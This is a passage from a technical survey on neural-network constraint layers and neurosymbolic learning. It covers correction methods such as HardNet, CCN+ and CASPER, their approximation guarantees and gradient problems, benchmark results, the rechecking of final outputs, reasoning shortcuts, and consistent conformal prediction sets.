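| any, with few admissible outputs | any | softmax over the admissible outputs | list them | one score per admissible output | yes |
| yes-or-no labels | hierarchy | C-HMCNN | list each label's subclasses | one maximum per label | yes, with its own loss |
| yes-or-no labels | any clauses | CCN+ | elimination, exponential at worst | grows with the number of compiled rules | yes, with its own loss |
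| yes-or-no labels | any clauses | exact repair | none | a solver run if the prediction is inadmissible, exponential at worst | no |
| yes-or-no labels | any clauses | semantic probabilistic layer | circuit, exponential at worst | grows with the size of the circuit | yes |
| variables with several values | clauses over sets of values | CASPER | elimination, exponential at worst | one correction per variable, in order | partly |
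| numbers | linear inequalities, no more than there are outputs | HardNet | none | one formula | partly |
| numbers | any number m of linear inequalities | CAffNet | none | up to 2ᵐ − 1 candidate points | partly |
| numbers | convex region | solver layer | none | a solver run | partly |
| numbers | convex region, same for every input | RAYEN | find an interior point | one formula | partly |
| numbers | linear inequalities with "or" | Disjunctive Refinement Layer | elimination, can grow very quickly | one correction per number, in order | partly |
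| numbers | a short list of alternatives | MultiplexNet | list the alternatives | one transformation | yes |
| text | automaton or grammar | constrained decoding | build the tracker | one mask per token | usually added after training |

The worst cases may never occur with a real set of requirements, and the quickest way to find out is to try compiling them. If compilation fails for yes-or-no labels, exact repair is still possible if the system has time to run a solver. Methods that need no compilation also suit requirements that change often, such as rules that differ between hospitals.

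Running times can differ widely even on small problems. On the task of adding two handwritten digits, Konathala and colleagues found that one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with CASPER, 4.1 with the semantic probabilistic layer and 26.9 with CCN+.

### What a corrected network can still compute

Before choosing a layer, developers need to know whether a layer rules out any good answers along with the bad ones.

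For labels, CCN+, CASPER and exact repair do not change admissible outputs, so the network can still give any admissible output that its base network gives. With numbers, the base network will usually be slightly wrong, and the correction could make a small error larger.

With suitable weights and enough neurons, ordinary networks can approximate any function in a very broad class as closely as desired, a property called universal approximation. In *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Universal Approximation Guarantees*, which introduced HardNet, Min and Azizan (2024) prove that projecting outputs onto a convex region preserves this property. The proof uses the fact that projection never moves an output further from a target inside that region.

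Let r be the raw output, y its projection and t the target, which is admissible. Then

*‖r − t‖² = ‖r − y‖² + ‖y − t‖² + 2(r − y)·(y − t).*

The last term can't be negative. If it were, a short step from y towards t would lead closer to r. That step would stay inside the region, because the region is convex, so y would not be the nearest admissible point after all. It follows that

*‖y − t‖² ≤ ‖r − t‖² − ‖r − y‖².*

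In the budget example, where two shares may sum to at most 1, projection moves the raw output (0.8, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.4). If the target is (0.5, 0.3), this reduces the error from 0.42 to 0.14.

A base network that comes within some distance of the target function therefore stays within that distance after projection. The theorem requires a non-empty convex region for every input and a target function that always satisfies the requirements. For ReLU networks, the width of each layer must be at least the larger of n_in + 1 and n_out, where n_in and n_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs. This version of the theorem bounds the average error over all inputs. The same argument also bounds the largest error when the target function is continuous and the inputs come from a closed, bounded set.

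The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist. It doesn't give the number of layers needed or show that training will find the weights.

If the region has gaps, the step towards t may lead outside it, and the proof fails. A weaker bound remains. Since y is the nearest admissible point, it is at least as close to r as t is, so

*‖y − t‖ ≤ ‖y − r‖ + ‖r − t‖ ≤ 2‖r − t‖.*

The error can therefore at most double. In the motor example, the output must be at most 1 or at least 3. Suppose the right answer is 3 and the raw output is 1.9, which is off by 1.1. The correction moves it to 1, which is off by 2. Halving the base network's error offsets the doubling.

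### Corrections that miss the nearest output

Both bounds depend on finding the nearest admissible output, which several fast layers don't do. HardNet, for example, moves an output parallel to the boundaries of the inequalities it already satisfies. Suppose the second of two outputs must be at most 0 and at least a tenth of the first. The admissible region is then a thin wedge with its tip at (0, 0). If the target is the tip and the raw output is (0, 0.1), projection returns the target. HardNet lowers the second output to 0 while moving parallel to the other boundary, so it returns (−1, 0) and increases the error tenfold, from 0.1 to 1.

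Min and Azizan prove that HardNet still has universal approximation, because the growth is limited. Without equations, the error grows by a factor of at most

*1 + ‖A⁺‖ × ‖A‖,*

where A is the matrix of the inequalities, A⁺ is its pseudoinverse, and the bars measure how much a matrix can stretch a vector. For the wedge, this is about 21. The theorem assumes that A changes continuously with the input, that the inputs come from a closed, bounded set, and that no row of A is ever a combination of the others. Together these conditions prevent the wedge from becoming arbitrarily thin, so the factor has an upper limit. The base network can then compensate by being more accurate.

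For CAffNet, Zhao and colleagues prove universal approximation for any number of linear inequalities, even redundant ones. The inequalities must change continuously over a closed, bounded set of inputs and always leave an admissible output. One step of the proof assumes that a candidate point is admissible, but it may not be. In the budget example, if the first share must be at least 0.7, the candidate (0.6, 0.4) is inadmissible. The theorem still holds because the second network, which slides points along the boundary, can learn to output zero, and the layer then computes the exact projection.

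When the requirements contain an "or", correcting one number at a time can enlarge an error by an unlimited factor. In the earlier table row, a value y lies between a lower limit a and an upper limit b, and must be at most 1 or at least 3. Suppose the correct row is a = 1, b = 2.5 and y = 1, and the base network's only error is to give a as 1.001. If the Disjunctive Refinement Layer starts with a, it keeps 1.001. Then y can no longer be 1 or less, so the layer raises both b and y to 3, which turns an error of 0.001 into one of about 2.

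The layer can still return the right row, since it leaves that row unchanged when given it. But the final output is no longer guaranteed to be almost right when the base network's output is.

### How a projection removes part of the gradient

Training through a projection has a drawback that also affects exact projections. When the two budget shares sum to more than 1, the projected shares are

*y₁ = (1 + r₁ − r₂)/2 and y₂ = (1 − r₁ + r₂)/2.*

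The output depends only on the difference between the raw shares. Raising or lowering both by the same amount doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero in that direction, which is perpendicular to the boundary.

Suppose the raw output is (0.8, 0.6) and the right answer is (0.3, 0.3), well inside the region. The projected output is (0.6, 0.4), and the gradient of the squared error there is (0.6, 0.2). It has two parts:

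- (0.4, 0.4), perpendicular to the boundary, which would lower both shares
- (0.2, −0.2), along the boundary, which would lower the first share and raise the second

Only the second part reaches the base network. Training moves the raw output towards (0.7, 0.7), where the projected output is (0.5, 0.5) and the remaining gradient is zero. Both shares are still too high, but this example no longer changes the weights.

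For a single broken inequality a·y ≤ b, the projection multiplies the gradient by I − aaᵀ/‖a‖², which removes the part in the direction of a. When several inequalities are broken, HardNet removes the part of the gradient that lies in the span of their a vectors. If the number of broken inequalities equals the number of output components, the gradient becomes zero.

Min and Azizan produced this failure on purpose with a small network and one training example. With small training steps, the network got stuck at the boundary. It reached the target when they either made the steps ten times larger or added a second example whose gradient moved the shared weights. They expect the problem to be rare in practice because training averages over many examples. As a precaution, they suggest first training for a few rounds with a penalty for violations instead of the layer, so that most raw outputs are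 already inside the region when the layer is added. They did not use this warm start in their own experiments.

A more direct remedy is to penalise the size of the correction. The training loss becomes

*ordinary loss + (λ/2) × ‖y − r‖²,*

where the developer chooses λ. The gradient of the new term is λ(r − y), which points in exactly the direction that the projection deletes. At the point (0.7, 0.7), where training got stuck, it is λ(0.2, 0.2), so training lowers both raw shares. The penalty fades as the correction shrinks, so with small steps it only brings the raw output up to the boundary. Updates from other examples can then carry it across, and inside the region the full gradient returns.

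Konathala and colleagues analyse the same problem in CASPER, which averages the score of the allowed value with any higher scores. Suppose the scores are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 and only the first value is allowed. The layer's output depends on the first two scores only through their sum, so training can't make the base network score the first value above the second. The penalty raises the first score and lowers the second. In their experiments, it increased the share of optimal routes by 1.2 percentage points on the small Warcraft maps. The gain on the large maps was 1.1 points, no more than the variation between training runs.

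### Training through the layer or adding it afterwards

A developer can avoid lost gradients by training the base network alone and adding the layer afterwards. For CASPER's routes, this worked almost as well as training with the layer, but it left CAffNet's robot stuck near an obstacle. One likely reason is that a corrected command changes the robot's position and therefore its next input, and a controller trained without the layer never learned to handle the inputs that follow corrections. Adding the layer after training does less harm when each prediction is independent of the others.

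Training through a layer also takes longer. Min and Azizan report that training for the robot with two obstacles took 180 minutes for the network alone, 240 with HardNet and 758 with DC3. For an optimisation problem with 100 outputs, training took 36 seconds for the network alone, 189 with HardNet and 620 with DC3.

*PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) presents a package that supports both approaches and works with PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks. The developer writes the requirements in a text file, one clause or linear inequality per line, and a single function builds the layer from this file and the number of outputs. The developer can train through the layer by making it the last step of the network, or add it afterwards by applying it to finished predictions, which doesn't require access to the model's internals.

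The package makes requirements easy to enforce, but users still need to check that the requirements express what they intend. One example in the paper has the outputs TrafficLight, Red, Yellow and Green, and four clauses meant to ensure that a traffic light shows exactly one colour. Every clause contains "not TrafficLight", so all four hold when that label is absent. The inadmissible prediction from the running example, Red and Green without TrafficLight, therefore satisfies the clauses, and the layer would leave it unchanged.

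### Accuracy on artificial tasks

Developers of constraint layers usually report that their layers improve accuracy. Buleshnyi and colleagues tested this claim with NeSySy, their generator of artificial tasks, which can vary the requirements while keeping the rest of the task the same.

In the main experiment, each task had ten numbers as inputs and 15 yes-or-no labels as outputs. A program generated random three-part clauses. The difficulty depends on the clause-to-variable ratio, which is the number of clauses divided by the number of labels, so a ratio of 2 means 30 clauses. A separate network assigned labels to random inputs. Whenever its labels broke a clause, a solver replaced them with the set of labels that satisfied every clause and differed in the fewest places. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, 3,500 of them for training.

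The researchers compared a base network with three extensions. One was trained with a CCN+ layer, and another added exact repair after training. The third was a sequential model, which predicts each label from the base network's scores and the labels before it, and did not use the requirements. The table shows the change in the percentage of outputs with all 15 labels correct, compared with the base network.

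| Clause-to-variable ratio | CCN+ | Exact repair | Sequential model | Violation rate, base network | Violation rate, sequential model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.0 | +3.9 | +7.5 | 10.5% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.0 | +2.9 | +6.2 | 8.7% | 0.4% |
| 4 | −1.6 | +1.6 | +3.1 | 4.0% | 0.0% |

The standard errors are about 0.6 points for exact repair and between 0.8 and 1.4 for CCN+ and the sequential model. The gains from exact repair and the sequential model are clearly different from zero, but none of the CCN+ results in this table is.

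The base network did worst at a ratio of about 2. The requirements hardly affect the task when there are fewer clauses, and when there are more, so few outputs remain that guessing becomes easy. A set of 3,000 examples contained about 75 different outputs at a ratio of 2 but only about 15 at a ratio of 4.

Exact repair can't lower accuracy on this measure, because it changes only inadmissible outputs, which are always wrong. For the same reason, it can't raise accuracy by more than the base network's violation rate. At a ratio of 2, it turned a little over a third of the inadmissible outputs into correct ones.

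The same reasoning applies to a CCN+ layer added after training, since it also doesn't change outputs that already satisfy the requirements. If CCN+ did lower accuracy, the cause must be training through the layer, not its corrections.

In a second experiment, the researchers kept the ratio at 2 and varied the number of training examples.

| Training examples | CCN+ | Exact repair | Sequential model |
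|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | +0.8 | +5.3 | +8.4 |
| 400 | 0.0 | +6.1 | +9.4 |
| 4,000 | −0.6 | +2.9 | +6.1 |
| 8,000 | −0.9 | +2.4 | +4.8 |
| 16,000 | −1.3 | +1.7 | +3.9 |

CCN+ lost 1.3 points, with a standard error of 0.6, which is the best evidence here that the layer can do harm. Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned shortcuts that rely on the layer's corrections.

Requirements can make up for missing data, but they add little when the data already contain the same information. Both exact repair and the sequential model helped most when data were scarce. HardNet's large advantage in the curve-fitting experiment disappeared when Min and Azizan drew training points from the whole range of inputs instead of only the middle, with a mean squared error of 0.06 for HardNet and 0.04 for the network alone.

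The differences were larger for numerical outputs. Each task had ten numbers, and the clauses referred to intervals, such as "the first number is between 0.2 and 0.6, or the third is between 0.5 and 0.9". If the figures are changes relative to the base network, as Buleshnyi and colleagues describe them, the Disjunctive Refinement Layer raised the average error by 38% at a ratio of 2, while exact repair lowered it by 3%. Above that ratio, the layer timed out during compilation. Exact repair handled every ratio, and its improvement grew to 5% at a ratio of 4. This fits the mathematical argument that corrections can enlarge small errors when they don't choose the nearest valid output.

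For some numerical tasks, tighter requirements made the base network's predictions more accurate but moved them further from the region they allowed, so lower error does not indicate better compliance. Requirements that depended on the input were harder to learn. Dividing the inputs into up to five regions, each with its own formula, increased violations and reduced accuracy for every type of requirement.

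NeSySy can also hide the labels and show only whether they satisfy the formula. DeepProbLog, the older system that computes exact probabilities, received the formula in this setting, while an ordinary network had to predict the answer directly. DeepProbLog did better at intermediate ratios and with small networks, but the gap narrowed as the networks became deeper. The two performed about equally when the formula was very loose or very strict.

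### How far these results apply

Defenders of constraint layers have several good replies. The most important is that the way the researchers made the data may favor exact repair. When the generating network broke a clause, they corrected its labels using the same kind of solver as exact repair and the same rule of changing as few labels as possible. A learner that copied the generating network perfectly could then recover the right labels with exact repair, apart from ties. CCN+ makes its corrections in a fixed order, so it would sometimes choose different labels. Real data don't come from a solver, so exact repair may have less of an advantage on them.

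Whether inadmissible examples are corrected or replaced also greatly affects the task's difficulty. In a separate test, the base network got 71% of outputs right when a solver corrected these examples, but 91% when the program discarded them and drew new ones. The comparison of methods used only the harder version, with corrected examples.

A decline in accuracy would also be unsurprising if the experiments used the ordinary loss. The NeSySy paper mentions CCN+'s own loss but doesn't say whether the experiments used it.

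The order of the labels or numbers also matters, but each layer was tested with only one order. For the Disjunctive Refinement Layer, this was the order in which the outputs were numbered. The interval formulas also had to be rewritten for this layer. Each interval is an "and" of two inequalities, so a clause with three intervals can become eight clauses, which makes a time-out more likely.

Random clauses are also unlike many practical requirements, such as the simple exclusions that make up most of ROAD-R. On real applications, Stoian and colleagues report gains for networks trained through constraint layers:

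| Application | Measure | Without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gene functions, 8 datasets | area under the precision-recall curve | 0.225 | 0.241 |
| driving videos | frame mean average precision | 0.288 | 0.303 |
| synthetic tables, 5 datasets | F1 score | 0.430 | 0.458 |

These are relative improvements of 5% to 7%. The layers' developers reported the figures in earlier papers, and the summary doesn't include the spread over training runs. The figures also don't cover exact repair or a sequential model, so they can't show that a constraint layer is the best way to get the improvement.

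The sequential model's success is harder to dismiss, because it did not depend on the solver or the requirements. It suggests that much of the base network's weakness came from predicting each label separately. But the model does not guarantee admissible outputs, and at a ratio of 2 about one output in 90 was inadmissible. Buleshnyi and colleagues propose adding exact repair, which would make every output admissible and, on their measure, could only raise accuracy.

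The experiments didn't include semantic loss or semantic probabilistic layers. The tasks had 15 labels and were small enough to run on a laptop, so the results don't show how long exact repair would take with thousands of labels.

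## Checking a finished system

A proof about a constraint layer covers only the layer as designed. The finished system also depends on a compiler, limited-precision arithmetic, and code that runs after the layer, and a fault in any of these can produce an output that violates the requirements. Checking starts with these mechanical faults and then turns to questions that need human judgement.

### Rechecking every output

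The first check is a small, separate program that tests each final output against the requirements. It should read the original clauses or inequalities and share no code with the compiler or the layer, because an error in shared code would affect both the check and the system and go unnoticed. This check catches ordinary software faults. For example, if the network lists its labels in a different order from the layer, with Red and TrafficLight swapped, the layer enforces "if TrafficLight, then Red" instead of the reverse.

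Testing an output is easy, even though finding an admissible one can be hard. For ROAD-R, the test takes a single pass through 243 clauses, so the check can run on every output, both during testing and in use. When an output fails, the system needs a fallback, such as a preset safe output or exact repair. For numerical outputs, Buleshnyi and colleagues use the solver Z3 to find the repair with the smallest total change. Any failure means that an assumption of the proof doesn't hold, so developers should look for the cause.

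### Scores exactly at the threshold

The guarantee for CCN+ leaves out scores of exactly 0.5. If Red and Green both score 0.5, the rule "not both" caps Green at 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the layer leaves it unchanged. A program that applies every label scoring at least 0.5 then reports both colours. Requiring a score above 0.5 solves this case but violates the clause Red ∨ Green, because then neither label applies.

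Such ties are not especially rare, since a sigmoid returns exactly 0.5 whenever its input is zero. Rounding can also create them. For example, in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 1 − 0.49999997 gives exactly 0.5.

Testers should give the CCN+ layer raw scores at and very near 0.5. One way to prevent final scores of exactly 0.5 is to move any raw score between 0.499 and 0.501 to the nearer end of that range before the layer runs. This works because CCN+ only copies scores or subtracts them from 1.

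### Rounding error and solver tolerance

Numerical layers need a similar test at the boundary of the allowed region. Projection moves an output from outside the region exactly onto that boundary, as *Stable and Interpretable Multi-Mode Rheological Universal Differential Equations* (2026) shows for a HardNet layer in a model of how materials flow. Any outward rounding error then violates the requirement.

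Suppose two projects may together use at most 0.3 of a budget, and the network's raw output is (0.3, 0.4). The formula for a single inequality subtracts 0.2 from each share, which should give (0.1, 0.2). But computers store most decimal fractions only approximately. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, the second share becomes 0.20000000000000004 and the sum becomes 0.30000000000000004, so the recheck reports a violation.

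This violation is harmless, but others can be larger. *TAO* (2025), a paper on verifying neural-network computations, gives the standard bound for 32-bit arithmetic, a relative error of at most 2⁻²⁴ (about 6 × 10⁻⁸) per operation. A thousand such errors can compound to about 6 × 10⁻⁵.

Rounding errors are larger when raw outputs are large. Near one million, 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart. If a layer corrects a raw output of 1,000,000 to a limit of 0.3 by subtracting the excess, it rounds 999,999.7 to 999,999.6875, and the result is 0.3125, which is above the limit. Testers should try extreme raw outputs, and developers can clip raw outputs to a sensible range before the layer.

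A safety margin fixes this, like the tightened limits for projection layers. In the budget example, the layer can use a limit of 0.299999 while the recheck still uses 0.3. The margin has to exceed the rounding error plus any solver tolerance. Equations can't have a margin, so their recheck needs a stated tolerance that is acceptable to whoever uses the output.

### Steps after the layer

Code that runs after the layer can violate the requirement the layer enforces. Shares of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 sum to 1, but rounding them to two decimals gives 0.17, 0.17 and 0.67, which sum to 1.01. If Red requires TrafficLight, a filter that deletes low-confidence labels can remove TrafficLight and keep Red. Applying a threshold to each label separately after a semantic probabilistic layer can produce a forbidden combination. If a motor speed must be at most 1 or at least 3, smoothing can violate that requirement,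 because averaging successive outputs of 1 and 3 gives 2.

The recheck should run on the final output, just before a person or another program uses it. Developers should also repeat the test whenever they change a later step.

### Does the formula match the requirement?

A recheck based on the wrong formula accepts wrong outputs. For instance, the formula for CASPER's routes allows loops that a later program has to remove, and ROAD-R lacks a true rule about movement.

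One way to find such gaps is to show example outputs to people who know the task but have not seen the formula. The examples should include randomly drawn outputs that the formula allows, and outputs it forbids that differ from an allowed one in a single label. The reviewers mark each example as possible or impossible, and every disagreement with the formula needs an explanation.

Developers should also count how often the condition of each "if" rule holds in the network's predictions. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes models that satisfy "if P, then Q" by never predicting P. If 5% of the test pictures show a red light but the network predicts one in only 0.1%, perfect compliance with "if Red, then TrafficLight" is no evidence that it recognises red lights.

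### Admissible outputs that are wrong

A system can pass all these checks and still make mistakes. Suppose a picture shows an empty sofa, and the base network scores Cat at 0.9 and Animal at 0.2. A hierarchy layer such as C-HMCNN raises Animal to 0.9, so the system gets both labels wrong instead of just Cat.

The correction can also hide a sign that the network has made a mistake. "Cat but not Animal" is obviously wrong, but once corrected to "Cat and Animal" it looks like a normal prediction. Developers can preserve this sign by recording the raw scores and having a person review outputs that needed unusually large corrections. This doesn't catch errors where the raw scores are wrong but already consistent with the requirements.

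### Reasoning shortcuts

A network can even give the right answer while misreading every input. Suppose it reads two handwritten digits, a program adds them, and the training labels give only the totals. If every total is 1, each pair consists of a 0 and a 1. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 gets all these totals right and obeys the rules of addition, but it answers 2 when it later sees two zeros.

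This is a reasoning shortcut. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, describe shortcuts as unintended optima of training, meaning that the training loss is as low for the wrong reading as for the right one. More training of the same kind therefore gives no reason to switch. An overview by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explains the four factors that together allow a shortcut:

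- **The rules** give the same answer for different symbols. With two yes-or-no symbols a and b, the answer 2a + b identifies both, but "a or b" does not.
- **The training examples** don't separate the possible readings. A single pair of zeros with the total 0 would rule out the swap above.
- **The training loss** doesn't penalise wrong symbols, because it depends only on the answers.
- **The network** is flexible enough to learn the wrong reading.

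A network can satisfy its rules while confusing the symbols in them. Projects with labels for every symbol, such as ROAD-R, largely avoid this problem, which is most serious when people label only the final decision. For example, a driving system may learn from pictures labelled "stop" or "go", with the rule that it must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. If it mistakes pedestrians for red lights, it still stops every time. But if someone reuses it in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, it will drive on when there are pedestrians on the road.

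The guarantee still holds in this case because the decision always agrees with the rules and the predicted symbols. For the same reason, neither the recheck nor the accuracy of the decisions can reveal the shortcut.

### Counting shortcuts before training

If M combinations of symbols lead to the same answer, a network can read each of them as any of the M, which gives Mᴹ possible readings. In the earlier task of telling whether two binary digits differ, two combinations lead to each answer. That makes 2² × 2² = 16 readings, of which 15 are shortcuts. If the same network reads each digit separately, the only remaining shortcut is to swap 0 and 1.

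*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced rsbench, a set of test tasks with a program called countrss. The program uses a model counter to count the readings of the symbols that fit the training data. With every combination in the training data, it found six readings for the rule "all three symbols hold". These are the six ways to reorder the symbols, and only one is right. For "an odd number of the three holds", it found 24, because flipping any two symbols also preserves the answer. With only one training example, the count for the odd-number rule rose to 192.

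*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. If the rules fall into groups that share no symbols, a network can swap meanings within one group without affecting the others. Modular arithmetic also has symmetries. If only the remainder after dividing the sum of two digits by 4 matters, adding 2 to both digits doesn't change the answer.

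### Results on rsbench

Bortolotti and colleagues trained several kinds of model on three tasks and scored their answers and symbols separately. In the digit task, the model had to add two digits, which in training were always both even or both odd. In the pattern task, it had to decide whether sets of coloured shapes followed the same pattern. The driving task used computer-generated street scenes. The table gives average F1 scores over ten runs.

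| Model | Digits: answers | Digits: symbols | Patterns: answers | Patterns: symbols | Driving: answers | Driving: symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| concept bottleneck model | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

DeepProbLog got most of the sums right but almost none of the digits. The concept bottleneck model, which predicts symbols and then applies a learned formula instead of the rules, predicted symbols more accurately, but it had received labels for some of them. The tasks are designed to allow shortcuts, so the results don't show how common shortcuts are elsewhere.

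The researchers then changed the driving rules to those for an emergency vehicle. DeepProbLog's score for answers fell from 0.80 to 0.62, and Logic Tensor Networks' score fell from 0.82 to 0.72. The score of an ordinary network without rules fell further, from 0.93 to 0.47, so shortcuts can't be the only reason models fail when the rules change.

### Remedies and how well they work

The most direct remedy is to label some of the symbols, and a few labels can be enough. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) compares each input with prototypes, which are averages of the network's internal representations of labelled examples. With one labelled example per symbol, DeepProbLog's F1 score for symbols rose from 4% to 96% on the digit task and from 25% to 94% on the pattern task.

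These are the largest measured gains among the remedies here, but the method needs examples of the same symbol to form clear clusters, as handwritten digits do. Pedestrians in street scenes vary much more. The overview by Marconato and colleagues reports that neither prototypes nor ordinary symbol labels removed every shortcut on BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving pictures.

Training on several tasks at once also helps, because a wrong reading has to fit all of them. The overview rates this as fully effective on digit tasks but lists no tests on the others. The choice of tasks and examples matters. Suppose the training pairs are (4, 5) and (3, 2), and the network has to give both the sum and the product. Swapping 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 leaves both answers unchanged for each pair, although Marconato and colleagues state that only the correct reading fits. Adding the pair (3, 5) excludes the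 swapped reading, which would give a sum of 6 instead of 8.

Other remedies remove only some shortcuts. Requiring the network to reconstruct its input from the symbols prevents it from merging two digits into one symbol, but not from swapping their symbols. An extra rule can break a symmetry between symbols, but addition has no further rules to add.

If shortcuts remain, uncertainty estimates can show which symbols are unreliable. The bears method trains five to ten networks to fit the answers while predicting different symbols wherever possible, then averages their predictions. If some networks mistake pedestrians for red lights and others do the reverse, the average has low confidence for both but high confidence for green lights. Neurosymbolic diffusion models need only one network, and their confidence reflects their accuracy at least as well as with bears. Neither method corrects the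 symbols, but developers can use the estimates to decide which ones to label first.

To find shortcuts in a finished system, developers need to label the symbols in a sample of test inputs and compare the labels with the system's predictions. Without labels, they can train several networks and check whether they agree on the symbols. Disagreement between networks that all give the right answers indicates a shortcut, but agreement doesn't rule one out.

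### Sets of answers that are reliable and consistent

A system can also express uncertainty by giving a set of plausible answers. Conformal prediction makes such sets reliable using calibration examples, whose correct answers are known. Suppose there are 99 of these examples and the set should contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time. The program lists the probability that the network gave to each correct answer and takes the tenth lowest as a cut-off. If that is 0.2, the set for a new input contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.2.

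Separate sets for symbols and answers can contradict each other. For example, the sets might be {3, 8} for the first digit, {4} for the second, and {7, 11} for their sum. The only possible sums of these digits are 7 and 12, but the set for the sum includes 11 and omits 12.

COCOCO, the method Bortolotti and colleagues introduced in 2026, makes the sets consistent in one step. It keeps an answer only if some combination of symbols from the symbol sets leads to it, and keeps a combination only if its answer is in the answer set. In the example, this leaves 3 and 4 with the sum 7. A second pass would change nothing, because the remaining answers are exactly the ones that the remaining combinations lead to.

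If the rules are correct, the final sets contain the truth unless one of the original sets missed it. If each original set is 90% reliable, the final sets contain the truth at least 80% of the time. A developer who needs 90% can set both original reliability levels to 95%, which makes the sets larger.

The researchers compared COCOCO with an earlier method that revises only the answers. Both methods used DeepProbLog, with a target of 90% reliability for the original sets. The table describes the sets of symbol combinations, and "consistent" means the combinations agree with the answer set.

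| Dataset | Average size, earlier method | Average size, COCOCO | Contains the truth, earlier method | Contains the truth, COCOCO | Consistent, earlier method | Consistent, COCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chest X-rays | 5.3 | 2.9 | 91% | 83% | 55% | 100% |
| restaurant reviews | 75.1 | 53.5 | 90% | 83% | 78% | 100% |
| objects and their attributes | 6.3 | 5.9 | 92% | 84% | 94% | 100% |
| even and odd digits | 100 | 12.1 | 100% | 90% | 12% | 100% |

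COCOCO's conformal sets are smaller than the earlier method's and always consistent, but they leave out the correct answer more often. On the digit task, where the network had learned without symbol labels, the earlier method returned all 100 possible pairs, which is useless, while COCOCO returned about 12. COCOCO still didn't identify the digits, so conformal sets show the effects of a shortcut but don't fix them.

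Incomplete rules weaken the guarantee. In the object dataset, dogs and horses have the same listed attributes, as do cars and trucks, so the attributes can't always determine the class. The guaranteed reliability of the answer sets falls to 62%, although their measured reliability was 89%.

A variant lets the user limit the size of the sets. For the chest X-rays, Bortolotti and colleagues allowed at most two answers and five combinations. The sets contained the correct answer 91% of the time and the correct combination 89% of the time, above the guaranteed averages of 82% and 77%.

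COCOCO took at most 1.5 times as long as the underlying models, but the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of symbols. Its revision step can also produce empty sets, for example when the only candidate digits are 3 and 4 and the only candidate sum is 9, so the system needs a fallback. The reliability figures are averages over inputs like the calibration examples, so sets calibrated on one hospital's X-rays may be less reliable at another.
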